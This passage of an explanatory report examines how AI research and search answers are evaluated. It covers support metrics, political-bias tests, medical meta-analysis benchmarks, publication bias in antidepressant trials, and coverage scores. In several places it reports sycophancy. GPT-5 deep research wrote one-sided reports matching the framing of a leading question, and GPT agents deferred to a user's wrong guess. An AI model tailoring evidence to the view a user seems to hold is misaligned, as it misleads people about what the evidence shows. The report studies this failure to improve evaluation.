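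Perplexity's 97.5 percent needs particular caution because it seems inconsistent with the citation figures. Its average report had 30 statements and about six citations, and an accuracy of 58 percent implies that three or four of those citations were correct. Each correct citation should make its statement supported. But only about seven statements per report counted as relevant, and if 97.5 percent of those were unsupported, the average report had less than one supported relevant statement. Most of the correct citations may have been attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, or the averages may cover different sets of answers. Either way, the figure is weak evidence that almost nothing in Perplexity's reports had a source. The contrast between GPT-5's support and its balance doesn't depend on this figure.

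The figures also describe the products as they were in August 2025. Companies change such products often, and OpenAI has since released newer models, so the table shouldn't be used as a current ranking.

### What clears the flag

An answer needs only one opposing statement to pass the audit's test for one-sidedness. In the twenty-trial example, an answer that reported trials 1, 2, 3 and 6 would pass, although its three favourable trials and one null trial reverse the proportions in the pool. A long report could pass with forty arguments for one side and one for the other.

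The flag can also penalise an accurate answer. If all twenty trials had found no benefit, an answer that reported this would be flagged as one-sided, and the easiest way to avoid the flag would be to add an unfounded claim of benefit. An answer with only neutral statements is also flagged, because it doesn't include statements both for and against. Like the support metrics, the flag uses no information about the evidence pool.

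Shorter answers that cite fewer trials are also far more likely to be flagged, even when the trials are chosen just as fairly. If a system drew its trials at random from the twenty, all of them would point the same way 28 percent of the time if it cited four, and less than 2 percent of the time if it cited ten. GPT-5's reports were about four times as long as Copilot's, which may explain part of the difference between their rates.

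*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked people why they disliked particular AI answers on politics. Participants cited one-sidedness as a reason for 49 percent of the disliked answers that models gave by default, and for 45 percent of those in a "balanced" category. They also complained of false balance, where an answer treats both sides as equally right although the evidence favors one.

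### Leading questions and cooperative answers

A one-sided reply to a leading question may be cooperative, since someone who asks "Why should we ban bottled water?" has asked for reasons to ban it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put this question and its opposite to GPT-5 deep research and got a mostly one-sided report each time. The report against a ban argued, for example, that bottled water has a smaller environmental footprint than other packaged drinks, and that one university's ban had increased plastic waste because students bought other drinks instead. The researchers regard the one-sidedness as sycophancy, meaning the system sides with whatever view the user seems to hold. The two reports show that the system could find material for both sides, and that the wording of the question largely determined which side it presented.

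A test that Anthropic uses on its Claude models would probably give the same pair of reports a good score. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the test, which uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair makes similar requests from opposing political positions, such as a persuasive essay for each side. The main score, even-handedness, is high when a model helps both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A separate score measures how often answers acknowledge the opposing view.

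Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing perspectives in only 46 percent of its answers. For Grok 4, the figures were 96 and 34 percent. Two equally good one-sided essays are perfectly even-handed by this definition. In the twenty-trial example, a system could give four favourable trials to a user who asks why the treatment works and four null trials to one who asks why it doesn't. This would treat both users alike but give the first a badly distorted picture of the evidence.

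Anthropic ran the test itself, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. GPT-5 agreed with that grader's even-handedness ratings on 92 percent of a subsample, and agreement in a similar exercise with human graders was 85 percent. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces part of the disagreement to GPT-5, which sometimes passed a pair in which one response seemed helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic describes no search step, so the test covers how a model writes about politics, not how it selects sources.

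Other claims by developers are harder to check because the companies compared their own models on their own tests. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI's testing found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models. Anthropic states in its later system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions.

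Whether a one-sided answer is a fault depends on what the user wanted, and most people who word a query narrowly do not seem to want only one side. Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked participants why they had chosen their search terms in several studies reported in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. Only 5 to 11 percent said they were trying to confirm what they already believed. People may not recognise or admit that motive, but the finding weakens the defence that one-sided answers give users what they asked for.

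### How wording narrows the evidence

Leung and Urminsky ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants in total. When people wrote their own search terms on six topics, 9 to 34 percent of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. The direction of the lean correlated weakly with the person's existing belief (0.13 to 0.24).

To test whether the wording mattered, the researchers randomly assigned people to opposite searches, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Participants ran the search on Google and then reported their beliefs. On all six topics, beliefs moved in the direction of the assigned term, with differences ranging from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. In a follow-up on caffeine, people assigned to different terms all saw the same results, and their beliefs did not differ. The search results therefore caused the change,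 not the words people typed.

Another study replaced the Google results with answers from ChatGPT 3.5. The answers included the opposing view. The one about caffeine's health benefits, for example, included a warning that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Readers' beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy still differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which way the query leaned. An answer like the one about caffeine would not trigger DeepTRACE's flag, so the absence of a flag does not mean that readers will get the same impression whichever way they ask.

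Broader results reduced the problem. In one study, a search tool alternated results for the participant's own query with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". People who used it ended up with different beliefs from those who saw only results for their own query, and rated the results as equally useful and relevant. The researchers also asked people to consider, before searching, how the opposite term might have changed their beliefs, which reduced the gap but didn't close it.

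In those studies, people or the researchers worded the searches. A research agent writes its own searches, and *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested whether a user's guess influences them. Xiao and Yu built small invented collections with documents supporting a right answer and a wrong one. Some agents received only a question, such as who wrote a certain set of tables. Others also received a wrong guess: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

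The guess had a large effect on two models. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of runs in which the search returned any document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 43.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the drops were 41.0 and 42.0 points. Xiao and Yu detected no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

The drop in retrieval could have occurred without a bias in the GPT models toward agreeable evidence. Luna tended to repeat the guessed name in its queries, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words, so documents containing the wrong name would rank highly even if the agent was trying to check the guess. A search tool that relied less on exact words might return more of the contrary documents.

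Finding contrary documents did not always keep agents accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 retrieved them about as often with the wrong guess as without it, but were 15 to 22 points less accurate with it. Xiao and Yu also tried telling agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Qwen3-Next's accuracy rose by 23.0 points. MiniMax opened contrary documents more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory.

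All of these questions had a known answer, so the missing documents showed up as errors. On a disputed question, support scores would not show that documents were missing.

### Source diversity in later audits

Two audits from 2026 looked at which sources AI search products use. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) summarises one by Grossman and colleagues, who compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries. The sources overlapped little, with an average Jaccard similarity (the number of sources two lists share divided by the number that appear in either) below 0.2.

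Low overlap shows that the choice of product affects what evidence a user sees, but not that any product's selection is unrepresentative. Two systems that each drew four of the twenty trials at random would have an average Jaccard similarity of only about 0.12. High overlap wouldn't show that the selections are representative, since both systems could cite the same four favourable trials.

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also examined how answers use the sources they cite. They collected responses to 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. They mainly compared GPT-4o-mini, using web search, to Google's AI Overviews, with ordinary Google results as a reference. GPT's 100 most-cited websites had a similarity of only 0.25 with those in Google's ordinary results. Social media made up 0.1 percent of GPT's citations, compared with 8.5 percent for AI Overviews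 and 13.4 percent for ordinary results.

For a subset of 1,100 queries per system, the researchers split each answer into short facts and used an entailment model to estimate how far each cited source supported them. A source's coverage, *p_k*, is its average support across the facts in the answer. For an answer with *K* sources and an average coverage of *p̄*, unevenness is

(1/*K*) Σ |*p_k* − *p̄*|,

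which is 0 when the answer draws equally on all its sources. AI Overviews scored 0.177 and GPT 0.164. On the 338 queries where both had a valid score, the difference was no longer significant.

In AI Overviews, coverage of sources with a negative tone was 13.8 percentage points below the average for the answer, and coverage of social media and forums was 22.1 points below. Tone had no significant effect for GPT. An AI Overview can therefore cite a critical source but use little of its content, so its citations can be more varied than its text. The score doesn't show whether a neglected source deserved more space. A negative tone also isn't the same as a contrary finding, since the report of a null trial may be neutral in tone.

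In the twenty-trial example, each source in Answers A and B supports one of four statements, so every *p_k* is 1/4 and both answers get a perfect score of 0. If Answer A also listed the report of trial 6 without using it, coverage would be 1/4 for four sources and 0 for the fifth, and unevenness would rise to 0.08. The measure can therefore detect a contrary source that an answer cites but ignores, although removing the citation would return the score to 0.

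Most of the 11,000 queries were requests for information from around 2018, not disputed questions, and Huang and colleagues did not label which side each source took. They propose an audit of politically charged queries that would label each source's side.

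## Medical meta-analysis as a test of evidence selection

For most disputed questions, nobody has a list of the evidence pool, so an audit such as DeepTRACE can't check an answer's balance against it. Medicine often has one. In a meta-analysis, researchers search several databases for earlier studies, screen them against a protocol that sets out which studies count, extract the data and combine the results statistically into one estimate. If they publish the list of included studies, anyone can check another selection of evidence against it, study by study.

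### Eligibility criteria

Protocols usually define eligible studies by population, intervention, comparison and outcome, often with further rules about study design and dates. Xie, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Meta-Analysis Articles from Nature Portfolio*, illustrate this with a published meta-analysis of whether staying on an antidepressant prevents relapse:

- Population: adults with major depression who had gone into remission while taking an antidepressant
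- Intervention: continuing the same drug
- Comparison: switching to a placebo
- Outcome: relapse by the end of follow-up

The reviewers found 40 eligible trials, all randomised and double-blind. Many other trials cover the same topic but fail one criterion. Some enrolled patients who were still depressed, some compared two antidepressants without a placebo, and some studied bipolar disorder. A search would rank many of these highly because they share much of the question's vocabulary. A sentence that accurately reported one of them would pass any support check, even though the trial doesn't belong in the answer.

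MetaSyn, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, has 422 such meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals, about two thirds of them in clinical specialties. Around 50 annotators screened 34,375 candidate articles, kept those whose full list of included studies they could recover, and matched the listed titles to PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. All the questions share one collection of 140,585 PubMed articles, most of which came up in searches for the included titles and therefore cover similar topics. Xie and colleagues tested systems on 86 of the meta-analyses and left the other 336 for training.

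### Scoring each stage

For each question, let *G* be the included studies that the annotators matched to PubMed, *P* the articles that the search returned, and *L* the studies that the finished report lists as included. The main scores are

retrieval recall = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

inclusion recall = |*L* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

inclusion precision = |*L* ∩ *G*| / |*L*|.

Both recall scores are forms of evidence recall. The difference between them shows how many studies a system found and then left out.

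MetaSyn also labels the direction of each meta-analysis's main conclusion as Positive, Negative or Mixed. Mixed covers conflicting, null and purely descriptive conclusions. A language model extracts the direction from the system's report, and the report scores 1 if that direction matches MetaSyn's label and 0 otherwise.

If the twenty trials were the reference set, Answers A and B would both have an inclusion recall of 4/20 and an inclusion precision of 4/4. The direction label could separate them, because a review of all twenty trials would be Mixed, and a judge would probably label Answer A Positive and Answer B Mixed. But the label is coarse, so an answer with two favourable and two null trials would also be Mixed, although it overstates the evidence for a benefit.

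### Half of the studies go missing after the search

The search worked well when it could return many articles. Xie and colleagues' best retriever, trained on other meta-analyses, found 84.2 percent of the included studies in its top 100 results and 91.7 percent in its top 200. BM25 found 64.6 percent in its top 100. But few RAG systems pass 200 documents to the language model. On a subset of 12 questions, the top five results contained only 33.4 percent of the included studies.

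In the simplest setup, a language model received the eligibility criteria and the titles and abstracts of all 200 articles, then wrote a report in one pass. On average, about 17 of the 200 belonged to the reference set. Three other, more elaborate systems also used the trained retriever. ProtoMA screens articles in batches before writing, while GPT-Researcher and Open Deep Research search repeatedly. The table gives averages, in percent except for the number of studies.

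| System | Studies listed per report | Inclusion recall | Inclusion precision | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.6 | 51.2 | 71.1 | 51.2 |
| One pass, GLM-5.1 | 12.0 | 51.0 | 73.5 | 51.2 |
| One pass, GPT-5.4 | 10.2 | 48.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| ProtoMA, GPT-5.4 | 9.3 | 39.3 | 62.9 | 59.3 |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 30.3 | 76.7 | 52.3 |
| Open Deep Research, GPT-5.4 | 4.5 | 27.2 | 75.6 | 51.2 |

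The one-pass systems had access to more than 90 percent of the included studies but listed about half. According to ProtoMA's records, its search missed 20.7 percent of the reference studies, screening rejected another 40.0 percent, and the remaining 39.3 percent reached the report.

A better search would not have helped the one-pass systems much. When Xie and colleagues put every reference study at the top of the 200 results, GPT-5.4's inclusion recall moved from 48.4 to 48.6 percent. Taking the first 12 articles from that ranking would have reached 74.4 percent. When they gave GPT-5.4 only the reference studies, it still listed just 48.0 percent of them, although the prompts set no limit on the length of the list, and eight of its 86 reports included no studies. GPT-Researcher's recall, by contrast, rose from 30.3 to 48.8 percent with the better ranking.

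Some of these rejections may be reasonable, because the one-pass model saw only abstracts, which may omit the detail that makes a trial eligible. Human reviewers can open the full article. GPT-5.4's inclusion recall was almost the same (47.4 percent) when it had to write its own criteria, so knowing the criteria was not the main difficulty.

### Missing studies and wrong conclusions

Systems that missed more studies did not clearly reach more wrong conclusions. Open Deep Research had the lowest inclusion recall of the twelve configurations and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the trained retriever had the highest, yet each got the direction right for 44 of the 86 questions. The correlation between inclusion recall and correct direction is 0.20 across all twelve configurations and −0.23 across the nine one-pass configurations, which combined three models with three retrievers. The best configuration got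 53 directions right, but with so few questions, the difference between 44 and 53 could easily be chance.

Selection may still do harm. A system can lose half the evidence and still reach the right conclusion if the losses fall evenly on both sides. If a system drew ten of the twenty trials at random, null trials would outnumber favourable ones 98 percent of the time. One-sided losses are the ones that would reverse a conclusion. MetaSyn's scores don't use the findings of individual studies, so they can't show whether the half the systems missed had different findings from the half they listed. The correlations also compare whole systems, and comparing individual reports might show that incomplete ones were wrong more often.

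Other influences on the direction could hide an effect of missing studies. The models may have known some of the published conclusions from training, which Xie and colleagues could not check. A model can also misread a complete set of studies.

None of MetaSyn's nine measures is a support metric. Besides the inclusion scores and the direction, they cover screening accuracy, agreement with the reviewers' inclusion and exclusion criteria, coverage of key findings, and the report's structure. So the benchmark shows that selection is incomplete, but not that incomplete reports score well for faithfulness. The one-pass reports rarely listed a study that wasn't among the retrieved articles, at most 0.13 per report on average. That suggests invented references were rare, but a real reference can still follow a statement that it doesn't support. Running a citation checker on the same reports would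 test whether they score well. High citation precision alongside an inclusion recall of 50 percent would be direct evidence that faithfulness metrics can miss incomplete selection.

### Limits of the reference lists

On average, the annotators could match only 67.7 percent of the listed titles in the test set to PubMed. In the antidepressant example they matched 33 of the 40 trials, so a system could score 100 percent for inclusion recall and still miss seven trials. Reviewers also search trial registries, conference proceedings and other databases, and studies found only there may differ from those in PubMed. The direction label comes from the full set of studies, so a system could correctly summarise everything available to it and still be marked wrong.

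MetaSyn also treats the reviewers' selection as correct. Reviewers can overlook eligible studies, and other teams estimate how many by sampling articles that nobody has judged. The selection can also be out of date. Of the 1,135 articles in the trained retriever's top 20 results that were not on the reviewers' lists, 55 percent came out after the year the reviewers stopped searching. Some of these could be eligible trials that the reviewers had no chance to include. The benchmark counts such trials as errors, although a user asking the question today would want to know about them. After Xie and colleagues removed the later articles and refilled the list, recall in the top 20 rose from 53.5 to 66.4 percent.

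### When the right studies are supplied

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) removes the selection step by giving models the studies behind each review's conclusions. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Models receive full articles where these are openly available and abstracts otherwise. They then choose one of five answers: the outcome is higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another, the effect is uncertain, or the data are insufficient. Annotators kept a question only if usable studies carried at least 75 percent of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. Errors therefore come mainly from how a model reads and weighs the evidence.

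The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4 percent of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4 percent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The figures aren't comparable with MetaSyn's direction scores, since the questions differ and MedEvidence has five possible answers instead of three.

Models did worst when the reviewers considered the effect uncertain, because the models tended to give a more definite answer. They were also less accurate when the reviewers rated the evidence as less certain. Asking models to describe each study's design and grade its evidence did not remove the problem. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lacked scepticism towards weak studies.

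They also measured how often the individual studies agreed with the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5 percent of the time when every study agreed and 41.2 percent when none did. A review can have good reasons to differ from all of its studies, such as when several small trials each fail to detect a difference that becomes clear once their results are pooled. DeepSeek V3 also decided what each study showed, by answering the question from that study alone. When every study agreed, the model had therefore already given the right answer from each one separately, which makes the 92.5 percent less surprising.

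Support metrics can miss these errors. Suppose one small, poorly designed trial reports a benefit, but the reviewers call the effect uncertain. A model that answers "higher" and cites the trial has a supporting source, and no study is missing, but it has given the trial too much weight. Neither a faithfulness score nor an inclusion recall of 100 percent would reveal this error.

MedEvidence covers a fairly easy part of systematic reviewing. Polzak and colleagues chose reviews with at most 12 included studies, all in PubMed. They did not test searching, screening or formally assessing bias.

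### Antidepressant trials that journals left out

A system could find every published trial, read each one correctly and still give a distorted answer, because the published literature is itself a selection. Researchers can measure this selection for drugs in the United States, where a company seeking approval must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not it publishes them. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials.

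| FDA's view of the result | Trials | No publication | Article presents result as positive | Article presents result as not positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 1 | 37 | 0 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 22 | 11 | 3 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94 percent) appeared positive. The FDA's analysis found that only 38 of 74 (51 percent) were positive. The unpublished trials included 3,449 of the 12,564 patients. The journal articles also made the drugs look 32 percent more effective overall, with increases of 11 to 69 percent for individual drugs. The published results exaggerated a real effect, since the drugs still did better than placebo in the FDA's data.

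An answer that cited all 51 published trials would have perfect evidence recall when measured against a collection of journal articles, but 69 percent when measured against the FDA's list, and most of the missing trials would be unfavourable. Eleven of the published articles also presented an unfavourable result as positive. A system that accurately reported one of them would pass AIS even though the statement itself, not just the selection of studies, conflicted with the FDA's analysis.

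If the same publication rates applied to the twenty trials, nearly all five favourable trials would appear in journals. Of the fifteen null trials, about nine would stay unpublished, four or five would be published as favourable, and one would be published as null. The literature would then contain roughly nine favourable reports and one null report. Answer A, with its four favourable trials, would be a fair sample of that literature, since four reports drawn at random from the ten would all be favourable 60 percent of the time. No system could write Answer B from that literature, because Answer B needs three null reports.

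Other biases affect which published results readers notice. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) added 31 trials of newer drugs to the original 74. The FDA judged half of the 105 trials positive. Of the 77 published trials, only four had articles that said unambiguously that the drug had not beaten placebo in that trial. Five other articles reported a non-significant main result, but their abstracts concluded that the treatment worked. This is a particular risk for systems that read only abstracts, as the one-pass systems in MetaSyn do. Positive trials also had about three times as many citations as negative ones (92 versus 32), so a search tool that favoured highly cited papers would tend to favour positive results.

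The published articles gave little sign that anything was missing. A funnel plot, a common check for missing trials, plots each trial's effect against its precision. If small trials show larger benefits than big ones, small unfavourable trials may be missing. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the published data showed no such pattern on visual inspection for any of the 12 drugs, even though 23 of the 74 trials had no published results.

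Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that were not positive (47 percent), compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. Publication inflated the standardised effect by 0.05 (from 0.24 to 0.29), half the earlier 0.10. The inflation fell to about zero when the team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, although those are also the doses that had succeeded in trials. The researchers suggest that new rules on registering trials and reporting results played a major role in the improvement.

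The problem extends beyond antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review, found examples for around 50 treatments across 40 conditions. These examples can't show how common the bias is elsewhere, so the 94 and 51 percent figures shouldn't be applied to other fields.

### Publication bias in automated research

Some AI systems now propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers, starting from a search of the literature. Kargi Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that these systems will amplify publication bias. The argument begins with a "null result gap":

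gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true or replicate.

Chauhan calculates the gap for psychology as 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 comes from a large project in which about 36 percent of 100 published studies replicated, and the 0.92 is an assumption about how often the literature presents its hypotheses as successful. The difference is therefore a rough estimate, and a failed replication doesn't prove that the original hypothesis was false. Turner and colleagues provide stronger evidence of selective reporting because they compare the regulator's files with journal articles on the same trials.

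The claim about amplification is more speculative. Chauhan assumes that retrieval, writing and automated review each favour positive evidence, by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, and multiplies them to get about 2.18. The factors are loosely based on other research. In one cited study, strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published. In another, language models overgeneralised the claims of scientific papers in 26 to 73 percent of their summaries. These findings make it plausible that each stage adds some bias, but they do not give the size of any factor. Multiplying the psychology gap by all three produces 1.22, but a difference between two proportions cannot exceed 1. Chauhan says that the result is an index, not a probability, and that nobody has measured the factors in a working system.

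Chauhan also predicts that AI-written papers will enter the literature and that later systems will cite them as independent confirmation. The paper supports this with reports of invented citations in conference papers. These reports show that machine-made errors can get into print, but not that later systems cite AI-written papers as confirmation. Chauhan acknowledges that this part of the argument has no direct evidence.

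One proposed remedy is for developers to publish their collection's null-result coverage, the share of its indexed findings that are negative, null or failed replications. In the journals' version of the twenty trials, coverage would be about 10 percent. A reader could tell that null results were scarce, but not whether this was because the treatment usually worked or because null trials had gone unpublished. Distinguishing the two would require a record of all twenty trials made before anyone knew their results, such as a trial registry.

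## Scores for how much relevant evidence an answer covers

A coverage score is the share of items on a reference list that an answer contains. The items can be facts, sources or connections between ideas. Unlike a support metric, a coverage score falls when an answer omits something on the list. MetaSyn's inclusion recall and Ragas' context recall work in a similar way. Few questions outside medicine come with a published list of the relevant studies, so evaluators usually have to write the list themselves.

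### Nuggets in the TREC RAG track

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs to compare search systems, has a track for RAG. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the track scores coverage. Research groups received a collection of web passages and 105 requests, called narratives, each a few sentences long. One narrative is about the social impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion and the business side. Systems had to answer each narrative in at most 400 words and cite passages for each sentence.

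Scoring takes five steps:

1. NIST's assessors take passages that the participating systems returned and grade each one from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (covers at least four parts of the narrative).
2. Several language models extract nuggets, short facts that a good answer should contain, from every passage graded 1 or higher. GPT-4.1 then merges their lists and removes duplicates.
3. Models mark each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is useful but optional. Assessors can reword or split nuggets and change these labels.
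4. A person or a model reads each answer and decides whether it supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all.
5. The main score ignores optional nuggets and gives no credit for partial matches:

strict vital recall = vital nuggets that the answer fully supports / vital nuggets.

In the sports example, one answer fully supports the vital nugget that athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial. It only partly supports two other vital nuggets, about international events and business interests. If these three were the only vital nuggets, the answer would score 1/3.

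A second, more lenient score, sub-narrative coverage, is the share of the narrative's parts for which the answer fully supports at least one nugget. Among the 20 submissions scored by hand, the best had a strict vital recall of 0.39 and a sub-narrative coverage of 0.70.

Because the nuggets come from passages that many systems found, an answer can lose marks for evidence that its own search missed. None of the support metrics can penalize these omissions. But a nugget can't come from a passage that no system returned. Assessors also had time to judge passages from only the three highest-priority submissions of each group, and for only 22 of the 105 narratives.

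### How well automatic scores match human ones

Models can do some or all of the assessors' work. Upadhyay and colleagues compared three levels of automation with a process in which people graded the passages, edited the nuggets and matched them to the answers. Strict vital recall agreed best with the human scores when a model did only the matching. It agreed worst when models also graded the passages and wrote the nuggets without editing. Grading passages seems to be a weak point. In a separate task, groups submitted automatic relevance grades, and the best agreed with the assessors' grades at only 0.30 to 0.34.

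Even when a model did only the matching, all 20 submissions scored higher than when people matched the same nuggets. The average rose from 0.25 to 0.34, and one system went from 0.37 to 0.50. The order of the systems changed much less, with 14 of the 190 possible pairs reversed. Automatic nugget scores are therefore a reasonable way to rank systems, but a score of 0.50 doesn't show that a system covered half of the vital facts. Agreement was weaker on individual narratives than on whole submissions.

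The 2026 track raised the limit to 1,024 words and added side-by-side comparisons, in which people chose between answers. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one team's seven systems. One tied for the highest vital coverage of any submission on the first batch of narratives, at 0.892. People compared two of the team's other systems, a cheaper one built on the open-weight model GLM-5 and one built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The GLM-5 system did better on the first batch, where assessors judged answers as a whole, despite its lower coverage. The GPT-5.6 Sol system did better on the second batch, where assessors used the nuggets as a guide.

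So people who judge without a list do not always prefer the answer that covers more of the list. The change in instructions may not explain the whole reversal, though, because the two batches had different narratives, 17 in one and 25 in the other. Automatic preferences were no more stable. In the team's own tests on 20 topics, changing only the judge model moved one system's win rate from 17.5 to 45 percent.

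### Required sources

A list can also consist of documents. Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *DR³-Eval*, a different team from the one behind MetaSyn, wrote 100 research tasks around files that volunteers had supplied, such as reports, spreadsheets and videos. Each task has its own fixed collection of web pages. Some are supportive pages, which people checked for the evidence needed to answer. Others are distractors, which look relevant but are outdated, one-sided or inaccurate, and the rest are noise. The score adapts an idea from DeepScholar-Bench, a 2025 benchmark for academic reports that looks for irreplaceable literature:

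citation coverage = |*D*_req ∩ *D*_cited| / |*D*_req|,

where *D*_req is the set of files and pages that the task requires and *D*_cited is the set that the report cites.

Xie and colleagues also measured support by scoring factual accuracy, the share of claims that their cited sources support. Their benchmark therefore shows how coverage and support scores each respond when evidence becomes harder to find. The researchers enlarged each collection from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens by adding distractors and noise, while keeping all of the supportive pages.

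| Model | Citation coverage, small collection (%) | Citation coverage, large collection (%) | Factual accuracy, small collection (%) | Factual accuracy, large collection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 48.5 | 87.0 | 82.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.4 | 45.3 | 84.5 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.3 | 36.6 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.2 | 30.0 | 56.4 | 58.8 |
| Average of all eight models | 47.7 | 35.5 | 67.1 | 66.3 |

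On average, the reports lost a quarter of their citation coverage, while factual accuracy barely changed. A developer who tracked only the support score would have missed the drop in coverage. These models are no longer current, but the comparison is more about the scores than the models.

Better searching recovered some of the lost coverage. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, coverage rose from 21 percent when the search agent had one round to 51 percent with five, then fell to 48 percent with seven. Replacing the standard search method with BM25 cut Gemini's coverage from 50 to 31 percent on a medium-sized collection.

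The benchmark is designed to avoid disputed questions. Xie and colleagues wrote each question after choosing the evidence, so that it would have one well-defined solution. They discarded 105 of 280 candidate tasks because they had several plausible interpretations or no unique path to an answer. The twenty-trial example has no obvious set of required documents, since any fair sample of the trials would be enough.

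### Knowledge trees

A flat list treats every item alike, so it can't distinguish a report that touches on many subjects from one that explores a few in detail. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) arranges the items in a tree. Each tree starts from a Wikipedia article and follows its links up to three steps away. Claude Opus 4.8 chooses which links to keep, then writes a research question and, for each link kept, a test of whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. The benchmark has 144 questions and 44,102 tests, or about 300 per question.

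A judge model marks each connection as covered or not, and the scores combine from the outer branches inward. Breadth, *B*, measures how much of each main branch the report covers and gives every branch equal weight. Depth, *D*, measures how far the report follows chains of connected subjects, with reduced credit where a link in the chain is missing. The overall score is

coverage = √(*B* × *D*),

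so a report can't make up for very low breadth with depth alone. For example, a breadth of 0.9 and a depth of 0.1 give 0.3, whereas 0.5 on both gives 0.5.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score of 16 agents, at 57.0 percent, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51.0 and o3 Deep Research at 49.5. Grok scored higher than o3 on breadth but slightly lower on depth. Three experts rated 72 reports, and their ratings matched the overall scores fairly well. The rank correlation within each question averaged 0.83, compared with 0.60 for a flat count of covered tests.

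Weighting each branch equally makes sense when the branches are different subjects, because a subject with many small subdivisions would otherwise dominate the score. It would be a poor choice if the branches were the two sides of a dispute. If a tree sorted the twenty trials into one branch for benefit and one for no benefit, the five favourable trials would get as much weight as the fifteen null ones.

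### A complete answer key

Nuggets, required sources and knowledge trees all depend on someone's judgment about what to include. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids much of this reliance on judgment by using Formula 1 races, where public timing data records nearly everything a question is about. Models received the data and had to explain a team's decision, such as when to change tyres.

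Fixed rules derive the answer key from the same data. For a question about one driver's tyre strategy, the key lists the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the changes of tyre type and the finishing position. For a question about an undercut, where a driver stops before a rival to gain time on fresh tyres, it lists both drivers' stopping laps, whether the move worked and the time gained. The rules produced 7,253 questions from 157 races. Santillana compared the models on a sample of 207 questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

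Another model extracts the claims from each explanation, and a program checks them against the data. Precision is the share of these claims that the data supports, and faithfulness scores are calculated the same way. Recall is the share of facts in the key that the explanation states correctly. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

| Model | Precision, English | Recall, English | F1, English | Precision, Portuguese | Recall, Portuguese | F1, Portuguese |
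|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |

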